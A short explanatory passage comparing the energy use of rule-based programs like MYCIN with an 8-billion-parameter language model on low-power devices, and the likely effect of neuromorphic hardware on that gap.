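Handwritten rules have a large energy advantage over learned models on small devices. If a program like MYCIN executes 5 million instructions at 30 picojoules each, it uses 0.00015 joules to check all its rules. A language model with 8 billion 8-bit parameters uses about 0.3 joules just to fetch them for one token, roughly 2,000 times as much. A device with a tiny battery may therefore have to use rules, however cheap its chip is. Successful neuromorphic hardware would make this less common by reducing the energy that learned models need. It would save little energy in rule-based programs because they already use almost none.
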